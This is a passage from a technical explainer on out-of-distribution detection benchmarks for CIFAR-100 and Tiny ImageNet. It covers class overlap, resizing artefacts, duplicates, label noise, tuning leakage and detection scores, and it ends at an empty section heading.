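CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 need different lists of images to remove. The CIFAR-10 list removes dogs, which are not a CIFAR-100 class and so belong in the test for a CIFAR-100 network. It also has only 1,203 images, so using it for CIFAR-100 would leave in at least 1,299 of the 2,502 images that show CIFAR-100 classes.

Places365 also contains images that overlap with the CIFAR datasets. In 2021, Yang and colleagues counted 1,305 overlapping images for CIFAR-10 and 2,727 for CIFAR-100, which leaves 35,195 and 33,773 of the 36,500 test images. Both OpenOOD papers nevertheless report removing 1,305 images for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, while *OpenCIL* uses 33,773 images.

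For anyone running the benchmark, the code matters more than the papers. The OpenOOD (2022) repository has a folder for lists of benchmark images, and its evaluator downloads the benchmark data automatically. A paper can avoid ambiguity by reporting how many images the evaluator scored.

It is also sometimes unclear which Tiny ImageNet images a paper uses. Liang and colleagues describe theirs as test images, while *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) uses the official validation set. Both sets have 10,000 images. Matching by class requires labels, so the cleaned versions probably come from the validation set.

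### Unfamiliar images for tuning and training

Many detectors have settings to tune, so OpenOOD v1.5 includes unfamiliar images for tuning. Zhang and colleagues hold out 50 images from each of 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and exclude those classes from the test. They choose the settings with the highest AUROC on these 1,000 images and the 1,000 familiar tuning images. They then keep each method's settings the same for all six unfamiliar test sets, whereas ODIN in 2017 used separate settings for each one.

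This is a fairer test, but the tuning images still come from Tiny ImageNet, the source of one of the two near-OOD sets. A setting that works well on those images could therefore help more on that set than on CIFAR-10, which supplies no tuning images.

Some methods also need unfamiliar images during training. Outlier exposure, the best known, trains a network to classify familiar images as usual and to spread its probability evenly over the classes when an image is unfamiliar. For a CIFAR-100 network, each unfamiliar training image adds a penalty proportional to

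−(1/100) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₀₀)

The penalty is lowest, at about 4.6, when the network gives every class a probability of exactly 1%. It rises to about 6.8 if the network gives one class 90% and splits the rest equally among the other 99.

The danger is that the training outliers may include the classes in the test. The network then simply learns to recognise those classes, and the test no longer measures how it handles something new. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2022 version of OpenOOD had this flaw, and they built a new set of outliers called TIN-597 to fix it. They constructed it by elimination:

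1. Start with the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.
2. Remove the 200 that are in Tiny ImageNet, which leaves 800.
3. Use WordNet to find and remove 203 more that are related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classes, which leaves 597.

The name TIN-597 is confusing because TIN is the usual abbreviation for Tiny ImageNet, and TIN-597 contains none of Tiny ImageNet's classes. Both sets take their pictures from ImageNet, so a network trained on TIN-597 could learn to recognise the general look of ImageNet photographs, which would help it on the Tiny ImageNet test even though the classes are new. CIFAR-10 is a useful check on this because its photographs come from elsewhere.

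*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* instead removes the 42 overlapping classes from Tiny ImageNet and uses the remaining 158 as training outliers. OpenOOD uses many of the same classes for testing, so a network trained with one benchmark's outliers may be unsuitable for the other's test.

### Holding back some of the classes

Open-set tests avoid the problem of mismatched sources because they draw the known and unknown classes from a single dataset. Zhang and colleagues trace this practice to a 2018 paper by Neal and colleagues.

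In the Tiny ImageNet split with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the network trains on 10,000 images instead of 100,000. If the test uses the official validation images, it has 1,000 images from known classes and 9,000 from unknown ones. Because of that imbalance, an AUPR from this split is not comparable to one from a more balanced test.

Two other common tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, combine the two CIFAR datasets. The network learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown images come from 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with them. The official test sets provide 4,000 known images and either 1,000 or 5,000 unknown ones. Both datasets take their photographs from the same original collection.

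CIFAR-100 can also be divided on its own into known and unknown classes, and the choice of classes affects how closely the unknown ones resemble the known ones. The 2022 version of OpenOOD divides them evenly, while Liang and colleagues chose 80 known classes at random and left 20 unknown. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* uses 40 known classes and 60 unknown. Those sizes are consistent with a split within the superclasses, where two of the five classes in each superclass are known and three are unknown. A network might then be trained on maple and oak and tested on palm, pine and willow as unknowns.

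Splitting within superclasses guarantees that every unknown class has close relatives among the known ones. A random choice of 40 known classes does not. For a given unknown class, the chance that the other four classes in its superclass are also unknown is

(59/99) × (58/98) × (57/97) × (56/96) ≈ 0.12.

About one unknown class in eight would have no known class in its superclass, which would probably make it easier to detect. With Liang and colleagues' 80 known classes, the chance of this is only about 0.1%.

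The result of a random split also depends on which classes are held out. One split might hold out maple and train the network on the other four trees, while another might hold out all five. OpenOOD therefore averages its MNIST open-set test over five splits. Averaging makes the test more reliable, but it requires training a new network for each split. With other datasets as the test sets, one ordinary CIFAR-100 network can be tested on any number of them.

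Zhang and colleagues object mainly that dividing a dataset makes the task smaller and less realistic. A network trained on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes has far fewer ways to confuse a new object with a known one than a network trained on all 200. They argue that pairing CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 keeps most of the benefit of a split, because the photographs come from the same source, while letting the network train on all 100 classes. However, CIFAR-10 supplies only ten unknown classes, and researchers can't choose them to closely resemble particular CIFAR-100 classes.

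### Noise and corrupted photographs

Random noise is the easiest kind of unfamiliar image to make. A 32-by-32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Liang and colleagues made 10,000 images of uniform noise by drawing each number at random between 0 and 1. They made another 10,000 of Gaussian noise by drawing each number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then changing anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. About 62% of the numbers in a Gaussian image therefore end up as exactly 0 or 1.

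*Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* uses four synthetic sets of 25,000 images each, including uniform and Gaussian noise. Noise needs no labels and can't overlap with any class, so it doesn't need the cleaning that borrowed datasets require. But it doesn't resemble ordinary photographs, and a detector that rejects it may still accept photographs of objects outside the training classes.

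Corrupted test sets consist of real, labelled photographs that a program has damaged. They follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. The program applies 15 kinds of damage to each image, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, and leaves the label unchanged. CIFAR-100-C uses CIFAR-100's test images, and Tiny ImageNet-C uses Tiny ImageNet's validation images.

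Each photograph therefore has 15 × 5 = 75 damaged versions, and 10,000 photographs produce 750,000 images. The extra images don't remove the chance error from having only 10,000 different photographs, because a network that misclassifies a clean photograph will probably misclassify many of its damaged versions too.

These images still count as in-distribution by the class rule, so they mainly test whether a network stays accurate and calibrated when image quality drops. Borrowed images of new classes can't be used for that, because every label the network can give them is wrong.

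Corrupted images can also test whether a detector raises false alarms. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, the detector should accept altered images of familiar classes while still rejecting new classes. They use a random sample of 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, or about 133 for each combination of corruption type and severity. They also use ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in different styles, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes. OpenOOD v1.5 offers this test only for its two ImageNet benchmarks, so researchers studying CIFAR-100 have to build their own version.

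### What each kind of test controls

| Unfamiliar or altered images | What stays the same | What the test gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | The network and all its classes | Control over the source and processing of the images |
| Held-back classes | The source and processing of the images | The full set of training classes, and a single standard network |
| Pure noise | The network and all its classes | Any resemblance to real photographs |
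| Corrupted photographs | The photographs and their labels | New classes |

Held-back classes and the CIFAR-10 pairing are the most convincing tests of whether a detector recognises new classes, because differences in source give it little help. Other borrowed datasets offer more variety, but a good score on them is harder to interpret. A detector that rejects a Places365 photograph could be responding to the lack of a central object, the effects of shrinking a large picture, or an unfamiliar scene. Doing well on several kinds of test is better evidence than a very high score on one.

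### Tiny ImageNet as the familiar dataset

Tiny ImageNet usually supplies the unfamiliar images. The main exception is the open-set split, where 20 of its classes are familiar. None of the six OpenOOD (2023) leaderboards uses a network trained on all 200 Tiny ImageNet classes. Researchers who train such a network have no OpenOOD list of unfamiliar sets to follow, so their choices may differ considerably from paper to paper.

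CIFAR-100's overlap with Tiny ImageNet is just as much of a problem when Tiny ImageNet is the training set. Tiny ImageNet includes school buses, for example, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag a CIFAR-100 bus as unfamiliar. OpenOOD's out-of-distribution sets for ImageNet are a better starting point, because they should contain none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include Tiny ImageNet's 200. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories in a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that researchers selected by hand. The far-OOD sets are Textures, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O. All of these images would need to be shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels in the same way as Tiny ImageNet's, or the detector could separate them by differences in processing.

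OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 benchmark uses the 200 ImageNet classes in ImageNet-R, so the same network can also be tested on images in unusual styles. It is easy to confuse with Tiny ImageNet, which has a different set of 200 ImageNet classes.

At least one site, Wizwand, which collects benchmark results, has mixed up Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-200. It gives the same best far-OOD AUROC, 93.9%, for "TinyImageNet" and "ImageNet 200". Zhang and colleagues report that score for a method called ASH on ImageNet-200. Wizwand also lists an average of 91.17% for a method called G-ODIN on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and "TinyImageNet". That is the average of Zhang and colleagues' far-OOD scores for G-ODIN on CIFAR-10 (95.51%), CIFAR-100 (85.67%) and ImageNet-200 (92.33%).

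If a table shows a small network with 86% accuracy on "Tiny ImageNet", its detection scores are probably for ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified 86.37% of ImageNet-200 images correctly, while the networks trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet in Mukhoti and colleagues' comparison classified only about half of their images correctly.

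## Flaws in the test sets and what they do to scores

A high AUROC shows that a detector recognises new classes only if nothing besides class separates the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones. In some popular test sets, the method researchers used to shrink the images separated the two groups almost as well as the images' content did.

### Resizing artefacts

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, showed this with a detector that uses no neural network and cannot recognise any object. It starts from an image's total variation, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

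TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

The unfamiliarity score is the distance from the average of the training images:

S(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

An image gets a high score if it is much rougher or much smoother than usual. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the results were:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LSUN, old resized set | 95.70% |
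| ImageNet, old resized set | 90.53% |
| LSUN, replacement set | 44.13% |
| ImageNet, replacement set | 52.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14% |
| SVHN | 85.88% |

The two old sets are the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN. The confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had AUROCs of 90.7% and 88.3% on them, so measuring roughness worked better than using the trained classifier.

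Yang and colleagues, in their work on semantically coherent benchmarks, trace the problem to nearest-neighbour interpolation. This method fills each pixel of the small image by copying a single pixel from the large one and discarding the rest. Suppose a row of eight pixels has the brightness values

0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7.

Keeping every second pixel gives 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, and the squared differences between adjacent values add up to 0.97. Bilinear interpolation, which at half size averages neighbouring pixels, gives 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, and the squared differences add up to 0.41. Keeping every second pixel therefore produces a grainier picture, and CIFAR's photographs don't have this grain.

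The replacement sets use different photographs as well as a better resizing method. Tack and colleagues drew 1,000 new images from each of LSUN's ten categories and 10,000 from a 30-class selection of ImageNet, leaving out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, so some of the fall from 95.70% to 44.13% could in principle come from the change of photographs. A high score on the smoothness test means that a detector could succeed without recognising objects, but it can occur without a processing fault. SVHN's house numbers score 85.88% with no known fault in their processing, probably because they contain large plain areas.

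The artefacts helped some neural detectors far more than others. These are Tack and colleagues' AUROCs for CIFAR-10 networks on the old sets and the replacements, in per cent:

| Detector | LSUN, old → replacement | ImageNet, old → replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of an ordinary classifier | 90.7 → 87.5 | 88.3 → 87.4 |
| SupCLR, trained with class labels | 92.8 → 91.6 | 91.4 → 90.5 |
| CSI, trained with class labels | 96.3 → 92.1 | 96.2 → 92.4 |
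| Rot+Trans, trained without class labels | 92.8 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 86.7 |
| CSI, trained without class labels | 97.5 → 90.3 | 97.6 → 93.3 |

Rot+Trans trains a network to predict how an image has been rotated and shifted. It scores higher than ordinary confidence on both old sets but lower on both replacements, so testing only on the old sets would have led to the wrong conclusion. SupCLR trains a network to give images of the same class similar features, and CSI adds rotated copies as examples of unfamiliar images. With class labels, CSI's lead over SupCLR shrinks from 3.5 points on the old LSUN set to 0.5 on its replacement, which is less than the 1.5 points by which SupCLR's score on the replacement varies between runs.

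The largest fall is harder to interpret. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class, allowing for how widely each class spreads. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* quotes an earlier AUROC of 98.2% for this detector on resized LSUN, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, and reports 51.76%, close to chance, on a properly resized version. But the network behind the lower score had learned only 40 of CIFAR-100's classes, and the benchmark takes its tuning images from a separate source. Better resizing alone doesn't reduce the method to guessing, since *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Cho, Seol and Lee, 2021) lists the same detector at 87.9% on Tack and colleagues' replacement LSUN set, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset.

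Replacing the 32-pixel copies may not be enough for Tiny ImageNet. *Unified Benchmark* reports that the official 64-pixel images already contain noise from the course staff's resizing, and it instead makes new copies from the full-size ImageNet photographs. A benchmark that starts from the official download can choose a good method for shrinking the images from 64 to 32 pixels, but its images will still carry the effects of the first resizing. OpenOOD v1.5 still uses Tiny ImageNet, so running the smoothness test on its images would be an easy check.

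### What made ODIN's score fall?

Yang and colleagues present their new benchmark, which counts overlapping images as familiar, mainly as a correction for class overlap. Their main result uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar one. ODIN's AUROC falls from 99.8% to 88.8% on the new benchmark, and its FPR95, here the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, rises from 0.46% to 55.0%.

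But three things changed between the two scores, and an appendix to the paper gives the result after each change. Each cell below shows AUROC, then FPR95, in per cent.

| Detector | Test images, nearest-neighbour | Validation images, nearest-neighbour | Validation images, bilinear | Overlap reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 99.8 / 0.46 | 97.3 / 14.3 | 88.3 / 49.9 | 88.8 / 55.0 |
| Energy score | 99.5 / 1.56 | 95.9 / 22.8 | 90.2 / 45.6 | 90.4 / 50.6 |
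| MCD | 99.9 / 0.01 | 93.3 / 59.1 | 89.3 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 68.6 |
| UDG | 97.9 / 12.3 | 96.7 / 18.3 | 91.0 / 43.7 | 91.1 / 48.3 |

The change of interpolation accounts for 9.0 of the AUROC points that ODIN lost, but reassigning the overlapping images raised its AUROC by half a point. Changing the interpolation is a better-controlled experiment than Tack and colleagues' comparison, because it uses the same photographs and changes only how they are resized.

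Reassignment made FPR95 worse for all four detectors, by 4.6 to 7.1 points. The in-distribution set now includes Tiny ImageNet photographs of dogs and cats, which are probably less familiar to a network trained on CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own images. To accept 95% of this more varied set, a detector needs a looser threshold, which lets through more images of new classes.

Yang and colleagues switched from the test images to the validation images because only the validation images have labels. With the switch, ODIN's FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 14.3%, and MCD's from 0.01% to 59.1%. Such large increases are puzzling, because both sets have 50 photographs from each of the same 200 classes. One possible cause is that the two copies were prepared differently. MCD trains two classifiers to disagree on extra unfamiliar images, and Yang and colleagues found that it overfits those images and does poorly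 on other kinds, which may also have raised its FPR95.

### The highest score that class recognition can earn

Class overlap still matters because it limits the score of a detector that works as intended. Suppose that a share q of the supposedly unfamiliar images belongs to known classes, and that a detector scores those images as it scores ordinary familiar ones but recognises every new class perfectly.

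In a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the unfamiliar one shows a new class with probability 1 − q, and the detector always gets the order right. With probability q, it shows a known class, and the order is a coin toss. So

AUROC = (1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

Yang and colleagues put the overlap between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at around 15% in their introduction, but their detailed count is 1,207 in 10,000, or 12%. The other counts in this table are also theirs.

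| Familiar dataset and unfamiliar set | Share of overlap | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (introduction) | 15% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (count) | 12.1% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 24.3% | 87.9% |

ODIN's original 99.8% is well above either limit for CIFAR-10, and the Mahalanobis detector's 98.2% for CIFAR-100 and LSUN is 10 points above the limit for that pair. Scores above the limit mean the detector used cues other than class. FPR95 has a similar lower limit. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images should also accept 95% of the overlapping ones, so with an overlap of 12.1% its FPR95 should be at least 0.95 × 12.1% = 11.5%, but ODIN's was 0.46%.

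The weak point of this argument is the assumption that overlapping images look just like familiar ones. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that they don't. Their CIFAR-100 network classified 76.65% of CIFAR-100's test images correctly. When they added the 2,502 matching Tiny ImageNet images, its accuracy on the combined set was 69.56%. The accuracy on the added images alone must then be

(0.6956 × 12,502 − 0.7665 × 10,000) / 2,502 ≈ 41%.

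A detector might reasonably assign lower confidence to images that the network often gets wrong. Let r be the chance that it ranks an overlapping image as less familiar than an ordinary one. The limit is then 1 − q + qr, which matches the earlier formula when r is ½. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, r = 0.7 would raise the limit from 87.5% to 92.5%, so a score slightly above 87.5% proves little.

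ODIN's score on CIFAR-10 can't be explained in this way. Reaching 99.8% with an overlap of 12.1% requires r to be at least 98%, even if the detector never makes a mistake on a new class. It would have to treat practically every Tiny ImageNet dog as stranger than a typical CIFAR-10 image. With bilinear resizing, all four detectors score below 94.0%, which is consistent with the grain having been the main additional cue. (It doesn't prove that they now rely on class alone, since a detector can use the wrong cues and still do badly.)

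Overlap can also put detectors in the wrong order. Take a test for a CIFAR-100 network in which a quarter of the unfamiliar images show known classes. Detector A has an AUROC of 90% on new classes and correctly treats the overlapping images as familiar. Detector B responds only to image source, and has an AUROC of 85% on every kind of Tiny ImageNet image. Their scores are

- A: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%
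- B: 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 85% = 85%

B wins, although A is better at recognising new classes. Without the overlapping images, A would win by five points.

Matching class names misses some of the overlap. *Unified Benchmark* used WordNet to find 42 overlapping Tiny ImageNet classes, including subtypes such as school bus under bus. But this method can't detect a known object in a picture that ImageNet files under something else, such as the dog in a bucket that Yang and colleagues found. *Unified Benchmark* also found no overlap between LSUN and CIFAR-100 when it compared category names, whereas Yang and colleagues checked the pictures and found 2,429 overlapping images. Photographs of rooms tend to contain beds, chairs and tables, which are all CIFAR-100 classes.

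In OpenOOD v1.5, Tiny ImageNet may still overlap with CIFAR-100. If the benchmark removes only the 1,203 images mentioned in its paper from the CIFAR-100 test, about 17% of the remaining Tiny ImageNet images could show CIFAR-100 classes. A perfect detector would then reach an AUROC of only 92%, and a detector with a true AUROC of 85% would lose about six points.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR-100

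The in-distribution test images also have flaws. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 10% of CIFAR-100's test images have duplicates in the training set, compared with 3.3% for CIFAR-10. The dataset's creators had removed exact copies, but versions of the same photograph with slightly different cropping or colour could remain. A network can classify such a test image correctly by memorising its duplicate in the training set.

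Barz and Denzler used a neural network to measure how similar the images are and then inspected the closest pairs by hand. *Datamodels* (2022) instead estimated which training images most affect a network's prediction on each test image, and crowd workers then judged whether the pairs showed exactly the same object. The two definitions of a duplicate differ slightly, and nobody has records of where the photographs came from to settle doubtful cases. The 10% is therefore a careful estimate that depends on what one counts as a duplicate.

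As a repair, Barz and Denzler made ciFAIR, a version of both datasets that replaces the duplicated test images with new ones of the same kind. They report a drop in accuracy of 9% to 14% "relative to the original performance". This can't mean 9 to 14 percentage points for a typical CIFAR-100 network. Suppose that a network with 77.25% accuracy gets every duplicate right. Its accuracy on the other 90% of the images is then

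(0.7725 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 74.7%,

only 2.5 points lower. But its error rate rises from 22.75% to 25.3%, an increase of 11%. The reported figure therefore makes most sense as a relative increase in error.

Duplicates should also make calibration look better than it is. If the network is right about every duplicate and nearly 100% confident, those images have almost no gap between confidence and accuracy, so including them makes the average gap a tenth smaller than it is on the other images. The ResNet-110 in Guo and colleagues' 2017 study had an ECE of 16.53% on CIFAR-100. If it was overconfident in every bin, its ECE on new images would be about 16.53 / 0.9 = 18.4%. The network was badly overconfident by either figure. The effect after temperature scaling is harder to predict, because the 5,000 images used to fit the temperature come from the training set and may have duplicates among the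 other 45,000.

Duplicates could also inflate detection scores. OpenOOD v1.5 uses 9,000 of the official CIFAR-100 test images for scoring, and about 900 of them should have a near-copy in the training set. If those 900 rank above every unfamiliar image, a measured AUROC of 80.3% corresponds to (0.803 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 78.1% on new photographs. The actual effect would be smaller, since a good detector would rank most of those images highly even without having memorised them. Because all methods are scored on the same images, the duplicates probably distort comparisons less than absolute scores, though methods that memorise more would still have an advantage.

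### Wrong labels and measured calibration

Labelling mistakes work against the network, at least at first. Suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong, at random, and that a network has perfect calibration with respect to what the photographs really show. When it is 95% confident, it names the right object 95% of the time. But the label agrees with it only about (1 − e) × 95% of the time, ignoring the rare cases in which a wrong label happens to match a wrong prediction. The measured gap at confidence p is therefore about

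p − (1 − e)p = e × p.

If e were 5%, the gap at 95% confidence would be 4.75 points. The average gap for a network with 77% true accuracy would be 3.9 points, more than four times the ECE of about 0.9% that a perfectly calibrated network gets by chance on 10,000 images. The network would appear overconfident because of errors in the labels.

Temperature scaling can hide the problem without solving it. The validation images usually come from the same dataset as the test images, so they should have similar labelling mistakes. Fitting a temperature to them lowers the network's confidence until it matches the accuracy measured against the recorded labels, mistakes included. This improves the ECE but leaves the network underconfident about what is in the photographs. A temperature chosen by negative log-likelihood is especially sensitive to wrong labels. If the network gives a mislabelled image's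 recorded class a probability of 0.01%, that image adds 9.2 to the sum. If 5% of the images were like this, they would add 0.46 to the average.

Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be random, since people looking at 32-pixel photographs are more likely to confuse a maple with an oak than with a bus. If the same images are hard for the network to classify, most of the mistakes will be on images where its confidence is already low, and the gap at 95% will be smaller than the formula suggests. No plausible rate of labelling mistakes would explain a large error such as an uncorrected ECE of 16%. Differences of a few tenths of a point between recalibration methods are much less reliable, because a method may come first by matching the labelling mistakes better.

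Mislabelling one known class as another doesn't affect detection scores, since AUROC doesn't use the class names. A labelling error matters if it causes a known image to be counted as unfamiliar, or the reverse. Cho and colleagues looked at unfamiliar images that their CIFAR-10 detector had confidently accepted and found a few that were mislabelled, including one that CIFAR-100 lists as a fox. If a "fox" is really a dog, a CIFAR-10 detector should accept it, but the benchmark counts that as an error. Such images have the same effect as class overlap, on a smaller scale. Relabelling the test images would fix both problems, but OpenOOD v1.5 uses the official CIFAR-100 test set.

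### Tuning on the images to be detected

Choosing a detector's settings using test images gives the detector information that no user would have. The papers that Zhang and colleagues criticise for this include the one that introduced ODIN, where the settings were chosen from 210 combinations.

Tuning a detector on images from the test source raises its score mainly because the tuning images share the peculiarities of the test images. If nearest-neighbour resizing has made both sets grainy, tuning will favour whichever setting responds most strongly to grain. Holding out some images from the same source for tuning, as in the ODIN experiments, doesn't prevent this. Luck has a smaller effect, because an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of only about 0.3 points with 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution images. Even trying 210 unrelated settings on the test images and keeping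 the best would gain less than one point by chance.

The choice of when to stop training can leak information in the same way. Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, found that their detector did best after a particular epoch, which they couldn't easily identify without unfamiliar images. They avoided the choice by averaging the network's weights over training. Zhang and colleagues instead use the same validation images to choose both the detector's settings and which version of the network to keep.

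Training on unfamiliar images creates a more direct leak. In Yang and colleagues' repaired benchmark, three of the methods train on the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as unlabelled data and are then tested on its validation images, which show the same 200 classes. One is outlier exposure, and another is the researchers' own UDG, which first tries to separate known classes from new ones by clustering.

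This exposure gave no clear advantage in their results. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, plain confidence reached an AUROC of 77.85% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 76.99% for outlier exposure and 77.18% for UDG. With CIFAR-10, UDG beat plain confidence by 4.6 points on Tiny ImageNet, but it also gained 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, which it had not trained on, so most of the Tiny ImageNet gain can't come from having seen the test classes. The design is still a poor test of new-class detection, because a method could raise its score by exploiting the exposure.

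### Pretraining on ImageNet

A pretrained network may already have the same information. Many researchers take a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include all 200 Tiny ImageNet classes, and fine-tune it on CIFAR-100. German shepherd is not a CIFAR-100 class, so the fine-tuned network has no output for German shepherds, but it was pretrained on many labelled images of them, and its features may still distinguish them from wolves.

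Cohen and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet for their CIFAR-10 experiments, so they left ImageNet out of the unfamiliar sets. When they used a 30-class selection of ImageNet as the familiar dataset, they switched to CLIP, which had learned from images and captions. They wanted to detect unfamiliar images without class labels, and ImageNet pretraining would have supplied those labels.

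For a network pretrained on ImageNet, leaving out Tiny ImageNet removes only the most obvious overlap. Cohen and colleagues kept CIFAR-100 as an unfamiliar set, but their network had already learned many of its classes from ImageNet. A quarter of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, show CIFAR-100 classes. The same problem arises when CIFAR-10 is the unfamiliar set for a CIFAR-100 network, because dogs are new to the network if it was trained from scratch but not if it was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds. CLIP's training captions may well have covered most of the classes in both datasets.

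In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues normally train the classifier only on the familiar dataset, but they make an explicit exception for large pretrained models and also test CLIP and DINOv2. Pretraining is a sensible way to build a detector, since a user gains nothing by leaving out useful training data. The score then measures how well a network with broad knowledge can separate the classes of its current task from other things. Only a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 alone can show how detection works on classes it has never encountered.

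## What detection experiments have found

The simplest detection score is the classifier's own confidence, and researchers still use it as the baseline for later detectors. Many of those detectors are post-hoc methods, which keep the trained network and change only the formula that turns its logits or features into a score. Others change the training.

### Scores that use the logits

The earlier three-class network gave a camel photograph logits of 4, 2 and 1. If it gave a giraffe photograph logits of 1, −1 and −2, each logit would be 3 lower than the camel's, but the gaps between them would be the same.

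Maximum softmax probability (usually called softmax or MSP) is the confidence itself:

S(x) = max p_k

It is 84% for both animals, because softmax depends only on the gaps, so it can't separate them.

The maximum logit skips the softmax step and uses the largest raw score:

S(x) = max z_k

This gives 4 for the camel and 1 for the giraffe. The energy score uses all the logits:

S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

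The sum for the camel is 64.7, and its logarithm, the score, is 4.17. The giraffe's score is 1.17. (Some papers negate the score, so that familiar images have low energy.) If unfamiliar images tend to get lower logits overall, both scores can reflect that, but softmax can't.

Energy and maximum logit are close relatives. A little algebra gives

energy score = maximum logit − log(confidence),

which for the camel is 4 − log(0.84) = 4.17. The last term is close to zero whenever the network is confident, and with 100 classes it can never exceed log(100), or 4.6. It's no surprise, then, that the two scores get nearly the same results.

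ODIN goes back to softmax but changes two things. It nudges every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the network's confidence:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of log S(x; T))

It then computes the maximum softmax probability of the nudged image at a high temperature T. The nudge is meant to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones.

The temperature has its own effect. At T = 1,000 the camel's three probabilities are all very close to a third, and the largest is 33.39%. For large T, the score is approximately

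(1/K) × (1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T),

so without the nudge, ODIN ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average one. That difference is 1.67 for both animals, and ODIN can't separate them either.

### Scores that use distances

Distance scores ask how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average features μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely features spread around their class averages. Its distance is

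M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where h(x) is the image's feature vector. If the features are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squaring and adding up.

Suppose the three logits are the features, the average camel is at (6, 2, 1) with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1, and camel is the nearest class for both the camel and the giraffe photographs. The camel photograph differs from the average by (−2, 0, 0), which gives a distance of 1. The giraffe photograph differs by (−5, −3, −3), which gives 6.25 + 9 + 9 = 24.25.

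Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance M₀, measured from the average of *all* training images with their overall covariance:

relative distance = M(x) − M₀(x)

If the overall average is (2, 2, 2) and each standard deviation is 2, the background distances are 1.25 and 6.5, and the relative distances are −0.25 and 17.75. The subtraction helps because many features vary as much within a class as across the whole dataset. These features carry no information about class and add about the same amount to both distances, so their contributions cancel.

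The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It is the distance from the image's features to those of its k-th closest training image:

D(x) = ‖h(x) − h(k-th nearest training image)‖

With k = 1, if the closest training image to the camel is at (5, 2, 1) and the closest to the giraffe is at (3, 1, 0), the camel's distance is 1 and the giraffe's is 3.5. However, the detector has to store the features of the training images and search them for every new image.

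| Score | Camel | Giraffe | Familiar images score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84% | 84% | high |
| ODIN, T = 1,000, no nudge | 33.39% | 33.39% | high |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 1 | high |
| Energy | 4.17 | 1.17 | high |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 24.25 | low |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.25 | 17.75 | low |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 3.5 | low |

I chose these numbers so that the giraffe has low logits and lies far from the camels. Real giraffes may do neither.

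### Changing the training

Outlier exposure needs extra unfamiliar images for training, and its success depends on which ones.

Logit normalisation needs none. It divides the logits by their overall length before computing the training loss:

loss = −log( exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / (τ‖z‖)) )

Here y is the true class, ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits, and τ is a fixed constant. For the camel, ‖z‖ is √(16 + 4 + 1) = 4.58. Doubling all the logits would also double ‖z‖, leaving the loss unchanged. The network therefore can't keep reducing its loss by scaling up its logits, as it can under ordinary cross-entropy.

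### The OpenOOD v1.5 results on CIFAR-100

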